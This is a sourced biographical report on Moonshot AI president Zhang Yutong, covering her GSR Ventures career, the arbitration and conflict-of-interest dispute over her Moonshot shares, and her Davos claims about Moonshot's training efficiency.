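# Zhang Yutong (张予彤): from GSR Ventures partner to president of Moonshot AI

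## Who is Zhang Yutong, and what did she do as a venture investor?

Zhang Yutong (张予彤) is a Chinese technology executive and former venture capitalist. She is a co-founder of Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that develops large language models, and became its president in December 2025, responsible for strategy and commercial business, according to DoNews' *月之暗面杨植麟*. Before joining Moonshot, she spent more than a decade picking start-ups for GSR Ventures (金沙江创投, Jinshajiang), a Beijing venture capital firm, where she rose to managing partner before leaving in 2024. Allen Zhu (Zhu Xiaohu), a managing partner at GSR, has since accused her of concealing a shareholding in Moonshot, while Moonshot's founder has defended her. She is not Zhang Yutao (张宇韬), Moonshot's chief technology officer and also a co-founder, who has a doctorate in computer science from Tsinghua University in Beijing, according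 to Tech Buzz China's *ZHANG Yutao (张宇韬)* (2026).

Yang Zhilin, a computer scientist now in his early thirties, founded Moonshot in March 2023. He had earned his first degree at Tsinghua and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, and had worked at Google Brain and Facebook AI Research, according to AI Proem's *Moonshot AI's Founder*. The company's Chinese name, 月之暗面, means "dark side of the moon" and comes from the Pink Floyd album. Kimi is the name of both its assistant and its family of models. The first version appeared in October 2023 and could take in 200,000 Chinese characters at once, which the technology news site TechNode described as the longest capacity of any commercial model at the time. Kimi K2 followed in July 2025 as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Moonshot released a much larger successor, K3, in July 2026. In October 2026 it launched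 an upgrade that was better at coding, financial research and 3D design, and limited the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026).

Moonshot's valuation has risen quickly. TechNode put it at $3 billion after a funding round in August 2024, a few months before the dispute over Zhang's shares became public. Bianews' *歌词照进现实？* (2026) reported that it rose from $10 billion at the start of 2026 to $35 billion after a round in late July. In August 2026 Moonshot opened another round at a $50 billion valuation, but had not finished raising the money.

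### Education and early jobs

Zhang holds a bachelor's degree in electronic engineering from Tsinghua and a master's from Stanford. Zonebourse's investor-data profile, *Yu Tong Zhang*, lists the master's subject as management engineering, which Stanford calls management science and engineering. The trade publication AVCJ also placed her in Tsinghua's electrical engineering programme when it reported on her promotion in 2021, so copied profiles are not the only evidence for the Tsinghua degree.

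Her first jobs are harder to confirm. me.sh's *Yutong Zhang*, an automatically compiled profile, lists three employers before GSR: the consultancy BDA, the classified-advertising site Baixing.com, where she was a strategy manager, and the games company FunPlus, where she was vice president of operations. The profile is a poor source on its own, and refers to her as "he" throughout. Zonebourse also lists BDA and the vice president role, the latter at "Qujia", FunPlus's romanized Chinese name, and adds a post at Samsung Electronics. Only profile aggregators support the Baixing.com job.

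The dates do not fit together well either. The Network's *Yutong Zhang*, another aggregator, lists years and job titles without employers: consultant from 2005 to 2007, strategy manager in 2011, partner at GSR from 2012, and vice president of operations from 2014 to 2016. The matching title suggests that the last entry is FunPlus. If so, she held that job after joining GSR, whereas Zonebourse and me.sh both place it before. She may have held both jobs at once, or the years may be wrong. Sources also differ slightly on when she joined GSR, with TechNode giving 2011 and AVCJ giving 2012.

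### How a venture firm works

A venture firm invests mostly other people's money. The outside investors, called limited partners, are typically pension funds, university endowments, companies and wealthy families. They commit money to a fund for perhaps ten years and let the firm's senior investors, the general partners, choose the companies. The general partners charge an annual fee and usually keep about a fifth of the profit.

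The fund buys minority stakes in young companies, which raise money in rounds. The first is an angel or seed round, when the company may be little more than a few people and a plan. Series A, Series B and later rounds follow, each at a newly negotiated price. Even if the company's valuation rises, the fund gets its money back only at an "exit", when it sells its shares, usually because a larger company buys the start-up or the start-up lists on a stock exchange.

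Suppose a fund pays $1 million for a tenth of a new company. Later investors buy newly issued shares, which shrinks the fund's stake to a twentieth. A buyer then pays $300 million for the whole company, and the fund collects $15 million. The limited partners, who supplied the money, take back their $1 million and four-fifths of the $14 million profit, and the general partners divide the remaining $2.8 million. A partner who personally owned the same twentieth would keep all $15 million. Limited partners want to know what general partners own personally because a private stake can be worth far more to a partner than a share of the fund's profit, and it can pull her judgment away from the fund's interest.

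The law deals with this through fiduciary duty, the obligation to put first the interests of those one acts for and to tell them about any conflict. A general partner owes it to the limited partners. Guan Heng, an investor whom Sina's *追踪｜杨植麟“另起炉灶”之争，月之暗面未明之事* (2026) quotes, put it simply: a general partner has to protect the limited partners' interests. (The article is a repost of a Beijing Business Today report from December 2024.)

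A second duty arises when the partner joins a start-up's board, as venture investors often do in return for their money. Directors vote on the company's large decisions, such as whether to sell it or release a founder from a contract. They have to serve the company and all its shareholders, not only the fund that appointed them. A director who stands to gain privately from the outcome would ordinarily disclose this and stay out of the vote. Zhu holds to a strict version of the rule. In his account, published by Sina, a conflicted director must disclose the interest on the first day it exists, declare the conflict, and ask to be recused. How far these rules bind a particular director depends on the governing law and the contracts she signed.

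Investors also protect themselves by contract. Guan mentioned clauses that require a company to buy back shares, but added that even these do not fully protect the investor. Another common term requires founders to work full time for the funded company. Yang had such an obligation at his first company, in which Zhang had invested.

### The investments

AVCJ called Xiaohongshu Zhang's most significant investment as of 2021. The company, also known as Red, runs a platform where people post product reviews, travel diaries and short videos, and it also sells goods. Zhang is said to have come across it through a start-up competition at Stanford around 2013. GSR took part in the seed round that year and invested again in the Series A. AVCJ cited a valuation of about $6 billion in 2021, and TechNode gave $17 billion at the end of 2024. Neither reported how much GSR invested or what stake it kept,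 so those valuations aren't enough to calculate the return to its limited partners. Xiaohongshu was also one of the companies that invested in Moonshot in February 2024.

DeePhi Tech was the first of Zhang's investments to be sold. Yao Song, a recent graduate in electrical engineering, started the company on the Tsinghua campus in about 2015 to develop chips for artificial intelligence. It specialised in shrinking neural networks so that a chip has less to store and compute. One method was pruning, which removes the connections that contribute least to a network's output. Zhang had graduated from the same programme as Yao and brought GSR into the angel round. The Network lists her on DeePhi's board from 2016 to 2018, when the American chip company Xilinx bought DeePhi for $300 million. GSR's share of that sum would depend on its stake at the time, which AVCJ did not report.

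By 2021 she was concentrating on software for businesses. Her investments included Encoo, which automates routine office tasks, Black Lake Technologies, which makes software for factory floors, and Moka, which makes recruiting software. The Network dates her board seats at Black Lake and Moka to 2017. Zonebourse also lists Hashdata and Lingxi Technology. These are respectable investments in growing companies, but AVCJ and the profiles record no sale or stock market listing for any of them, so they reveal little about her results.

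The investment that most affected Zhang's own life was in Recurrent AI (循环智能), which sells AI for sales and customer service. Yang co-founded it in 2016, at 23, while a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon. TechNode dates Zhang's investment to the same year and describes her as an angel investor in Yang. The Network labels Recurrent AI "Series B", which would mean a later round, though the label may only record the company's stage when the profile was written. Zhu says Zhang signed the board resolution approving Moonshot's separation from Recurrent AI, which implies that she was also a director there. Her work for GSR therefore gave her both duties described above, one to the firm's limited partners and one to Recurrent AI and its shareholders.

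Unusually, part of GSR's return on Recurrent AI came in shares of another company, Moonshot. A person close to Moonshot told Beijing Business Today that Recurrent AI's existing shareholders received 9.5% of Moonshot and could sell those shares at once. Yang has said that Recurrent AI paid nothing for its stake.

A biography from a later appearance at Tsinghua lists two more angel investments, in Infinigence (无问芯穹), which builds computing infrastructure for AI, and Galaxea (星海图), a robotics company.

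Zhang seems to have found her best-known companies through the two universities she attended. She found Xiaohongshu through Stanford, and DeePhi came out of her own department at Tsinghua. Yang was also a Tsinghua alumnus, and the two had a longstanding connection, according to TechNode. Early-stage investors commonly work this way, since at the angel stage there is often no product to judge and they have to rely on what they know of the people. It also puts the investor closer to the founder than in a later round.

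### Her own record and the firm's

Sonny Wu and Richard Lim founded GSR in 2004, and it was already an established firm when Zhang arrived. She had no part in some of its most famous investments. Her profile at The Network mentions lessons learned from the founders of Didi, Qunar, Ele.me, Dazhihui and Red (Xiaohongshu), but only Red is credited to her by name. Allen Zhu led the first large rounds in the ride-hailing company Didi, the food-delivery company Ele.me, the financial-data company Dazhihui (Shanghai Great Wisdom) and the live-streaming company Yingke, according to the Milken Institute's *Allen Zhu*. Zhu supplied that speaker biography himself, so it is weaker evidence of who did the work than of what he claims.

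Zhu's biography does not list Xiaohongshu among its deals, while AVCJ, TechNode and Beijing Business Today all connect the company with Zhang. The omission slightly supports the usual attribution to Zhang, but the biography is undated and may be old. DeePhi is a clearer case because AVCJ states outright that she took GSR into the angel round, and the company's sale established what the investment was worth.

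According to the Zonebourse profile, Zhang received two honours before the promotion. China Renaissance, a Chinese investment bank, named her a "Young Outstanding Investor" on its 2019 list, and Forbes included her in its Midas Brink List of rising venture investors in 2020.

Accounts of Zhang's promotion to managing director differ on the date and on how many people held the title before her. AVCJ reported on 19 March 2021 that she had joined Zhu, James Ding and Lim as a managing director, the first woman among them, which makes her the fourth in the group at the time. More than three years later, TechNode wrote that GSR had promoted her in 2020 as its "second-ever" managing director, after Zhu. AVCJ's version is better supported because it dates from the time of the event and names the other three, whom GSR's team page still listed as managing directors after Zhang had left. The dates may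 be compatible if GSR decided on the promotion in 2020 and announced it the following spring. The counts are harder to reconcile, unless TechNode meant a narrower Chinese title that Ding and Lim did not hold. Chinese reports call both Zhu and Zhang 主管合伙人, usually translated as managing partner, and TechNode itself writes "managing director (partner)".

In either version, the promotion moved her into the small group that ran the firm. AVCJ counted 11 partners below the managing directors, four of them women. In a LinkedIn post that AVCJ quoted, Zhang wrote that she loved working with entrepreneurs from the early stages "as their best business partner and supportive friend."

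## How did she join Moonshot AI, and why did her former firm accuse her?

Zhang was still a managing partner at GSR when Yang founded Moonshot in March 2023. By the end of 2024 she had left GSR, and Yang was publicly calling her a co-founder with a corresponding shareholding. Neither has said when she became a co-founder, and much of the dispute depends on that date.

### From Moonshot's founding to her exit from GSR

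Yang gave his version of the founding in an open letter on WeChat on 6 December 2024, which Chinese media quoted at length. He wrote that in February 2023 he had agreed with Chen Qicong, the chief executive of Recurrent AI, that Moonshot would be a separate company and that Recurrent AI would get some Moonshot shares for free. He said written records of those talks exist.

Yang opened the company to outside investors that May, when it had 20 employees and no language model, according to ION Analytics' *Deal focus*. ZhenFund and HongShan (formerly Sequoia China), which had both backed Recurrent AI, joined an angel round in about June. An investment firm supported by the delivery company Meituan led the first part of a Series A in October. GSR was among the earlier backers that "did not keep pace", according to TechNode, so its known interest in Moonshot came through its stake in Recurrent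 AI.

In February 2024, Alibaba led Moonshot's largest early funding round, which raised more than $1 billion and valued the company at about $2.5 billion. According to reports summarised by TechNode, Zhang played a pivotal role and led the effort to bring in Alibaba from Singapore. She was a GSR partner at the time, but TechNode did not report in what capacity she acted or whether her partners knew.

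Signs of trouble at GSR appeared two months later. On the afternoon of 19 April, Zhu posted a stern message on WeChat about investors' fiduciary duty, then quickly deleted it. A person close to GSR told Beijing Business Today that the message was meant for Zhang. Reports that month said she had left the firm because of personal career plans. When rumours spread that she had joined Moonshot, the company said she had not officially taken a position there. On 24 April, Yicai Global (2024) reported that Moonshot had denied a separate claim that Yang had made $40 million by selling some of his stake.

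Three statements bear on when she became a co-founder. Zhu says that she held shares from the company's first day in 2023. Moonshot said in April 2024 that she had no official position. Yang wrote in December 2024 that he had invited her to join as a co-founder, but gave no date. These could all be true if she received shares in 2023 and a formal job only after leaving GSR. She would then have held a personal stake in Moonshot for about a year while she was a partner at GSR, which had its own indirect interest in the company. If she received the shares only after she left, most of Zhu's complaint would be unfounded. Yang did not offer a different date in the passages that the Chinese press quoted, so Zhu's is the only one on record.

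### The arbitration and Zhu's accusations

The dispute became public in November 2024, when investors in Recurrent AI filed a case at the Hong Kong International Arbitration Centre (HKIAC). Arbitration is an alternative to a lawsuit in which the parties agree by contract to let arbitrators decide, and the papers and the result usually stay confidential. The investors named Yang and Zhang Yutao, the chief technology officer. They did not name Zhang Yutong, possibly in part because arbitrators normally have power only over people who have agreed to arbitrate.

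Their complaint concerned consent waivers, which are investors' written agreements not to enforce a contractual right, in this case one that could restrict a founder from starting another company. People familiar with the case said Yang and Zhang Yutao had begun raising money and set up Moonshot before the investors signed any waivers.

Sources disagree about who filed for arbitration. TechNode and Beijing Business Today both list five investors: GSR, Jingya Capital (also called Eminence Ventures), Boyu Capital, Huashan Capital (WestSummit) and Wanwu Capital (Zoo Capital). Pandaily's *Moonshot AI Responds to Founder Yang Zhilin Being Taken to Arbitration* adds Recurrent AI itself, and Sun (2024), in *GSR Ventures Partner Responds to Arbitration Over Moonshot AI Spin-Off*, includes Sequoia China. The list of five is the safest. TechNode counted seven investors in Recurrent AI, and the two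 that did not file were probably Sequoia China and ZhenFund, which already owned shares in Moonshot and had little reason to challenge its founding.

David Morrison of the law firm MinterEllison, acting for the two men, replied that the case had no basis in law or fact. TMTPost's *Moonshot AI Faces Arbitration by Former Investors, Defense Lawyer to File Counterclaim* (2024) quoted him as promising a counterclaim, but this looks like a mistranslation, since the Chinese reports quote him as promising a defence.

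Zhu brought Zhang into the open on 5 December with another WeChat post. By his account, Moonshot began as a project inside Recurrent AI, which had developed it for more than two years. Taking it out of the company required proper approval from shareholders, and he said that they had never given it. The board's resolution came more than half a year late, in January 2024. Zhu also argued that the resolution might be invalid, because one of the directors had a large undisclosed stake in the new company. (Sun's English summary calls both Zhangs simply "Zhang". This director must be Zhang Yutong, since Zhu goes on to say that GSR dismissed her.)

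According to Zhu, Zhang had received 9 million Moonshot shares, or 14% of the company, while Recurrent AI's investors got 9.5% for nurturing the project for two years. TechNode, reporting on the post, described hers as "free shares". Zhu said GSR had dismissed her for deliberately hiding the stake. He accused her of breaching her duties to both GSR's limited partners and Recurrent AI's shareholders, and of violating business ethics and even the law.

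The accusation against Zhang matters to the arbitration, even though she is not a party to it, because Yang's main defence is that Recurrent AI's board approved the split. That defence would be much weaker if an undisclosed conflict of interest invalidated the approval. Whether a conflict would invalidate it depends on Recurrent AI's rules, the governing law, and whether the resolution would have passed without Zhang's vote.

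Reports in April said she had left for career reasons, which is hard to reconcile with a dismissal, though firms often announce a forced exit in neutral language. Zhu's deleted post shows that he was thinking about fiduciary duty in the month her exit became public, which fits his account. But he is a senior partner at one of the firms bringing the case, and GSR has published no document showing why she left.

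A letter from Zhu's own side raises a more serious problem with his account. Recurrent AI's lawyers sent it to Moonshot's investors on 11 March 2026. Reuters, which saw the letter, reported that Zhang had resigned as a Recurrent AI director in 2022, before Moonshot existed (republished by AsiaOne as *Moonshot execs in talks to settle dispute with shareholder*, 2026). Zhu had told Beijing Business Today that she concealed her shares while signing the board resolution of January 2024. She could not have signed as a director if she had left the board more than a year earlier. She may have signed in another role, perhaps for GSR as a shareholder, or she may have left one group company's board and stayed on another's. One of the two accounts may also be wrong.

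The date matters because a director's duty to declare a conflict generally applies while she is on the board. If Zhang left in 2022, it is harder to argue that she breached a duty to Recurrent AI's shareholders by keeping quiet in 2023 and 2024. Her duty to GSR's limited partners would not change, since she was a partner there until 2024.

### Yang's reply

Yang answered the day after Zhu's post. He wrote that every Recurrent AI director had signed the resolution, including those appointed by outside investors. He said Recurrent AI and Moonshot had also signed an agreement that fixed Recurrent AI's stake, released him and Zhang Yutao from their obligation to work full time at Recurrent AI, and set out how the two companies would cooperate. He had therefore, by his account, completed every step that Recurrent AI's investment contracts required of a departing founder.

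According to DoNews' *IPO前夜，月之暗面还埋着一颗7亿美元的雷* (2026), he also said he had given up half his Recurrent AI shares for nothing and had helped the company sell some of its Moonshot shares when the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank left it short of cash.

He wrote that besides technology, a company building large models needs skill in business, strategy and fundraising, and that he had little experience in these areas. He said Zhang was the most suitable person he knew and had been willing to take a risk and support him. Her shares, he wrote, were pay for her long-term work as a co-founder.

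A person close to Moonshot called Zhu's description of the grant a word game. Unlike the shares that went to Recurrent AI's shareholders, Zhang's vest in stages over four years, and only if she produces results.

Vesting is a good defense against the charge that she was given something for nothing. It is a weaker defense against the charge of a conflict of interest, because someone who expects to earn 14% of a company already has a strong reason to want it to succeed. It also matters when the four years began. If they began at the founding in spring 2023, she was earning Moonshot shares while working for GSR. If they began when she left GSR in April 2024, she was not, and would finish earning them in spring 2028.

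Zhu replied within half an hour that Yang had avoided all the key questions, and said he could not understand why Yang insisted on protecting Zhang. He had already offered to drop the claims against Yang and the founding team. He mainly wanted a public apology from Zhang. He told Beijing Business Today that the shares did not matter to him and that compensation was negotiable if she admitted fault.

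Outsiders disagreed about his motives. Wang Chao, founder of the think tank Wenyuan, thought an investor who had missed out on Moonshot was using the rules to pressure an entrepreneur. He thought the law might support this, but was less sure that it was moral. The person close to Moonshot similarly complained that these investors had not believed in the company at first and now wanted its shares. An anonymous investor thought the target was Zhang rather than Yang, and that the outcome would depend on whether her conduct had been flawed. Regret at missing a good investment may well explain why GSR cares so much, but it doesn't settle whether Yang needed GSR's consent or whether Zhang should have told her partners about the shares.

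### How large the grant was

If 9 million shares were 14% of Moonshot, the company had about 64 million shares, and Recurrent AI's 9.5% stake would have been about 6.1 million. Zhang's grant was about 50% larger than the stake given to Recurrent AI, where Zhu says the project began.

The two percentages are comparable only if they date from the same time. If 14% describes the company at its founding and 9.5% describes it in January 2024, by which time new investors had brought the total to 80 million shares, then Recurrent AI would have held 7.6 million shares and the gap would be smaller. But AsiaOne gives the 9.5% as a share of Moonshot's original stock, which suggests that both figures date from the same time.

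Every later funding round has diluted both stakes. The compensation that Recurrent AI and its investors now want can be used to estimate roughly how much. It equals 10.5% of the original shares, and one person familiar with the dispute told Reuters that it could be worth more than $700 million at the $30 billion valuation of a June 2026 fundraising. Since $700 million is about 2.3% of $30 billion, an original holding would have shrunk to a little over a fifth of its initial percentage. The table applies the same ratio to the other stakes.

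| Stake | Share of original company | Number of shares | Value at $30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang's grant, according to Zhu | 14% | 9 million | about $930 million |
| Recurrent AI's stake | 9.5% | 6.1 million | about $630 million |
| Compensation sought | 10.5% | 6.75 million | about $700 million |

These values rest on one unnamed person's estimate. They also assume that nobody has sold any shares, but Yang has said that Recurrent AI sold some of its own. Zhang's figure assumes that she earns the whole grant, and neither she nor Moonshot has confirmed the grant's size.

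### Consent, disclosure and pay

The two sides have often argued about different issues, with Yang mostly defending the approval and the pay and Zhu mostly criticizing the lack of disclosure. DoNews cites a review in which the business newspaper Yicai similarly wrote that Yang had explained why the grant made commercial sense but had not fully answered the questions about disclosure and conflicts of interest.

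Yang relies on the directors' signatures, whereas the investors say they never signed waivers. Both statements can be true, since a director's vote for a resolution is not the same as an investor giving up a contractual right. Recurrent AI's shareholder agreement would show whether the board's approval was enough or the investors also had to consent, and the resolution would show who approved the split and when. If Zhu has the date right, the approval came about ten months after the founding, after at least two rounds of fundraising and just before the Alibaba round. New investors putting in $1 billion would probably have wanted proof that nobody else had a claim on the company, which may explain the timing.

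GSR's and Recurrent AI's records could show whether Zhang disclosed her interest. GSR's partnership agreement would set out what she had to report to her partners, and any conflict declarations or emails from 2023 would show whether she reported it. Recurrent AI's register of directors would show whether she was on the board in January 2024, and its minutes would show whether anyone mentioned her shares. Yang's letter, as quoted in the press, is not evidence either way, because he may have known about the grant without knowing what she had told GSR.

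The grant agreement would be the best evidence of whether the grant was fair pay, because it would give the date, the number of shares, the start of vesting and the results she had to achieve. Without it, only rough comparisons are possible. According to *AI企业出海（五）* (刘, 周 and 赵, 2026), a guide from the law firm Han Kun, the whole pool of incentive shares at a Chinese AI company is usually 10% to 20% of its stock before it lists. By that standard, 14% for one person is very large. But such pools mainly reward employees, and founders normally hold their shares separately. In Chinese company records, each of Recurrent AI's three co-founders has 27.19% of its operating company. Compared with those holdings, 14% looks plausible for a junior co-founder who brought money and contacts.

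Zhang's grant looks far too large as a fee for arranging the Alibaba deal. At the $2.5 billion valuation, 14% would have been worth up to $350 million before dilution, more than a third of the roughly $1 billion raised. The grant makes sense only if Zhang was, as Yang says, a co-founder with years of work ahead of her. But that explanation makes it harder to avoid the question of when she started, because a co-founder from the first day would have been building Moonshot while she was supposed to be choosing investments for GSR.

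Whether the shares were fair pay and whether Zhang disclosed them to GSR are separate questions. Even if Moonshot's board had excellent reasons to give her the shares, she could still have been obliged to tell GSR about them.

### The case since 2025

By late February 2025, talks had failed to settle the arbitration. Yang had offered to give up some shares, but fewer than the investors wanted, according to a TechNode summary of reporting by the Chinese outlet 36Kr. Both sides had paid the HKIAC's fees, and the arbitrators were in place. Zhang might also face a separate case for breach of fiduciary duty, according to the same report.

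In the lawyers' letter of March 2026, Recurrent AI and some of its investors also accused Yang and Zhang Yutao of making false statements to investors and enriching themselves at Recurrent AI's expense. The lawyers alleged, without providing evidence, that servers holding important language-model data had been moved to a Moonshot subsidiary without permission in April 2023, and that Zhang Yutao had ordered other data deleted in September 2024. The data claims concern Zhang Yutao, the chief technology officer, not Zhang Yutong. Yang has denied wrongdoing, and Reuters could not establish whether the letter was accurate.

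The lawyers wrote that Zhang Yutong had received a significant Moonshot shareholding "for her personal benefit" and that someone had deliberately concealed this from Recurrent AI's shareholders. DoNews' *估值升至500亿美元，月之暗面为赴港上市“排雷”？* took this to mean that she received the shares after leaving Recurrent AI's board. Reuters could not confirm the claim about her shareholding. The lawyers said their clients were considering a separate action against her in the Cayman Islands. Chinese start-ups with foreign investors often register their holding companies there, and the law of the place of registration usually governs a director's duties, which would explain the choice. Moonshot has been closing its own Cayman holding company and moving investors' stakes to its main Chinese business, according to a Wall Street Journal report of 13 November 2026 summarised in Sacra's *Moonshot AI*. That would not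 necessarily protect her from a suit over her duties to Recurrent AI, a separate company.

Settlement talks had resumed by October 2026, as Moonshot prepared to list its shares. People familiar with the talks told Reuters they did not know whether an agreement was close. The arbitration was still open after two years, with no reported ruling, and the Cayman action had been threatened but not started. The demand for 10.5% of the original shares seems inconsistent with Zhu's remark in 2024 that the shares did not matter to him. However, GSR is only one of the investors, and the lawyers' letter did not name the investors behind it.

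Zhang did not respond to a request for comment after Zhu's post in December 2024, or to several emails that Reuters sent through Moonshot in 2026. Reuters could not establish whether she had ever commented publicly on the allegations. Her side of the story comes only from Yang and from unnamed people close to the company.

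## What has she done and argued as president of Moonshot AI?

Zhang's new title came out through a university event. On 8 December 2025, Chinese media reported that she had appeared at Tsinghua as Moonshot's president. People close to the company described her remit as strategy, commercialization, financing and some new products. These are largely the areas in which Yang had admitted a year earlier that he had little experience. Only those unnamed people have described her duties, but the title itself is well attested. Six weeks later the host of a panel in Davos introduced her as "founder and president of Moonshot AI". ("Founder" is generous, since Yang started the company and calls her a co-founder.)

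### The company since December 2025

A funding round at the end of December 2025 valued Moonshot at $4.3 billion. In May 2026 the company raised $2 billion at a valuation of more than $20 billion, according to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026). *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) reports that Moonshot's annual recurring revenue was $200 million in April and $300 million in June. Companies usually calculate this number by multiplying the latest month's income from subscriptions and regular usage by twelve, so June's figure implies about $25 million that month. Moonshot was then negotiating a round at a valuation of more than $30 billion, about a hundred times its annual recurring revenue.

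Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It is expensive by Chinese standards. Gordon gives its price as $15 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), against $0.87 for DeepSeek V4 and $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Moonshot was evidently not trying to be the cheapest Chinese supplier. It already had American users. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 agent with help from Kimi, and the delivery company DoorDash used an earlier version for lower-level work.

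In early September Moonshot applied confidentially to list in Hong Kong, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026). China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) reported that the company hoped to raise $3 billion and was discussing revenue-sharing deals under which Microsoft, Amazon and Google would host Kimi. A week later, Ruberry's *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (2026) described a possible second listing in Shanghai, which would raise more money and hedge against a crowded queue in Hong Kong. By October Moonshot had completed a private funding round that valued it at about $50 billion and was aiming to list in the first quarter of 2027, according to a Bloomberg report that China Daily cited.

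In a confidential filing, the exchange reviews a draft prospectus before the public can read it. No public version had appeared by early December 2026. When one does, it should describe Zhang's role and, if she is a director, state her shareholding, which directors have to disclose.

Zhang's job includes financing, so she probably worked on these rounds. TechNode credited her with the Alibaba investment of February 2024, but the journalists who covered these rounds did not credit her with any particular deal. They also did not connect her with the pricing of K3 or the talks with the American cloud companies.

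### Her argument at Davos

Zhang explained her view of Chinese AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2026, during a half-hour panel on "AI+", the plan China's government announced in August 2025 to spread AI through the economy. Gong Ke, a Nankai University professor also on the panel, said the plan aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

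Two transcripts of the panel exist, in Digital Watch's *China’s AI+ Economy* (2026) and Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*. Speech-recognition software evidently produced both, since one has "¢10" for the company Tencent and both have "a moon" for Muon, a training method Zhang mentioned. The transcripts agree closely on her arguments, so those are more certain than her exact words.

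When the host asked what kinds of support matter most for scaling up AI, Zhang answered that Moonshot had built a model comparable to the state of the art "by only using 1% of the resource" of similar frontier labs. She said the company had known from its first day that it could not afford simply to add more computing power, so it concentrated on fundamental research into efficiency. She added that much research never leaves the laboratory, while Moonshot had spent a lot of time on the engineering needed to make its own work at scale.

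Gordon quotes a neater version of her answer, in which the shortage "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency," but neither transcript contains those words. He may have tidied up what she said or taken the line from another session in Davos.

US export controls have kept the most advanced AI chips from Chinese developers. Grace Shao, an analyst who writes the AI Proem newsletter, told Fortune (2026) that Chinese labs are so short of computing power, money and talent that many are cautious with what they have. But this scarcity may not give them a lasting advantage. A method that halves the cost of training saves more for a company spending billions than for one spending millions, so richer labs also have good reason to look for such methods. They can also read about Moonshot's methods, which the company publishes.

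Zhang described China's advantages as well as its shortages. She said the country takes an "infrastructure first" approach, building highways, power plants and large data centers, and that this makes supply very cheap. 1001rss' *China's 'infrastructure first' approach a major advantage in AI arms race*, a copy of a press report, has her talking about electricity, so she probably meant the supply of power. China can have cheap power and still be short of computing, because cheap power lowers the cost of running chips but can't replace chips a company can't buy.

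She also pointed to the size of China's manufacturing and retail industries, which offer plenty of data and places to try AI out, and to the public's openness to new technology. As an example, she said that 85% of Chinese people think autonomous driving is safe and beneficial, a figure that had surprised her. Wang (2026), in *Distinct Chinese pathway for AI growth highlighted*, attributes the figure to "respondents", so it presumably comes from a survey, but Zhang did not name one. People who are open to a technology also won't necessarily pay well for it. Dowson Tong, the head of Tencent's cloud business, told the same panel that Chinese customers want a good return and look for ways to lower the cost of using AI.

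An economist from Oman asked Zhang whether AI was harming education and jobs. She did not think the effect was necessarily negative. Moonshot hires for general intelligence rather than specialization, she said, because AI can supply specialist knowledge on demand. She also expected companies organized by function to change. She said the ability to learn now matters more than experience because knowledge goes out of date so quickly, and that Moonshot was still having trouble finding enough suitable people.

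This is plausible for a fast-growing AI company, but it barely addresses the economist's question about workers elsewhere. It also fits poorly with her own account of Moonshot's success, because the two inventions she cited as examples of its efficiency depend on specialized mathematics and engineering.

### Did Moonshot use 1% of the resources?

Zhang did not say what she meant by "resource". It could mean the computing power used in one training run, all the computing power a company owns, or its whole budget. She also did not name the labs or models she was comparing.

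Money raised is the easiest measure to rule out. The Alibaba round alone brought Moonshot more than $1 billion, which would be 1% of a rival's funding only if the rival had raised more than $100 billion. No AI start-up had raised that much by January 2026.

Her claim does better if she meant the computing for a single training run. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations for each active parameter and each token of text. Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2, the base of its best models at the time, gives 32 billion active parameters (those that the model uses for any one token) and 15.5 trillion tokens. The calculation is then:

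6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. K2 took 0.6% of that, less than the 1% Zhang claimed. But Epoch's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, is about 2 × 10²⁵, and K2 took around a seventh of that. So 1% is defensible for the final run of the basic model against the very largest rivals, but much too low against smaller ones. The calculation also leaves out failed runs, experiments and the later training that made K2 a better reasoner.

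Moonshot had not published a cost that would settle the matter. In November 2025 CNBC reported, citing an unnamed source, that the K2 Thinking model had cost $4.6 million to train. Moonshot's team said on Reddit a few days later that this was not an official number and that the cost was hard to quantify because so much of it went on research and experiments. A comparison of final training runs omits those costs.

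Zhang's two examples give another way to test the claim, because Moonshot has measured what each one saves.

Muon is an optimizer, a procedure for changing a model's parameters after each batch of training text. The usual optimizer, AdamW, sets the size of the change for each parameter separately. Muon instead adjusts the change to a layer's whole grid, or matrix, of parameters. Often a few strong patterns dominate that change, and weaker ones that are also useful have little effect. Muon evens out their strength, so the model learns more from each step. Keller Jordan and other researchers introduced it in 2024 and showed that it worked on small models. Moonshot adapted it to larger ones, mainly by stopping parameters from growing too large and by adjusting the step size for grids of different shapes. Zhang claimed only that Moonshot was the first to make it work for training large language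 models. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025), Moonshot's researchers reported that Muon needed about 52% as much computing as AdamW to reach the same performance.

That is a big saving, but only a factor of two. A hundredfold reduction would take between six and seven independent improvements of the same size.

Kimi Linear, her other example, reduces the computation and memory needed to handle long texts. In ordinary "full" attention, a model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text a thousand times longer needs about a million times as many comparisons. The model also has to store information about every earlier token. Linear attention instead updates a fixed-size running summary with each token. The work grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but the summary can lose details. Kimi Linear therefore uses three layers of linear attention for every layer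 of full attention. Since only a quarter of the layers store information about every token, memory use falls by up to 75%. Moonshot also reported in its 2025 paper that Kimi Linear could generate text up to six times as fast when working with a million tokens.

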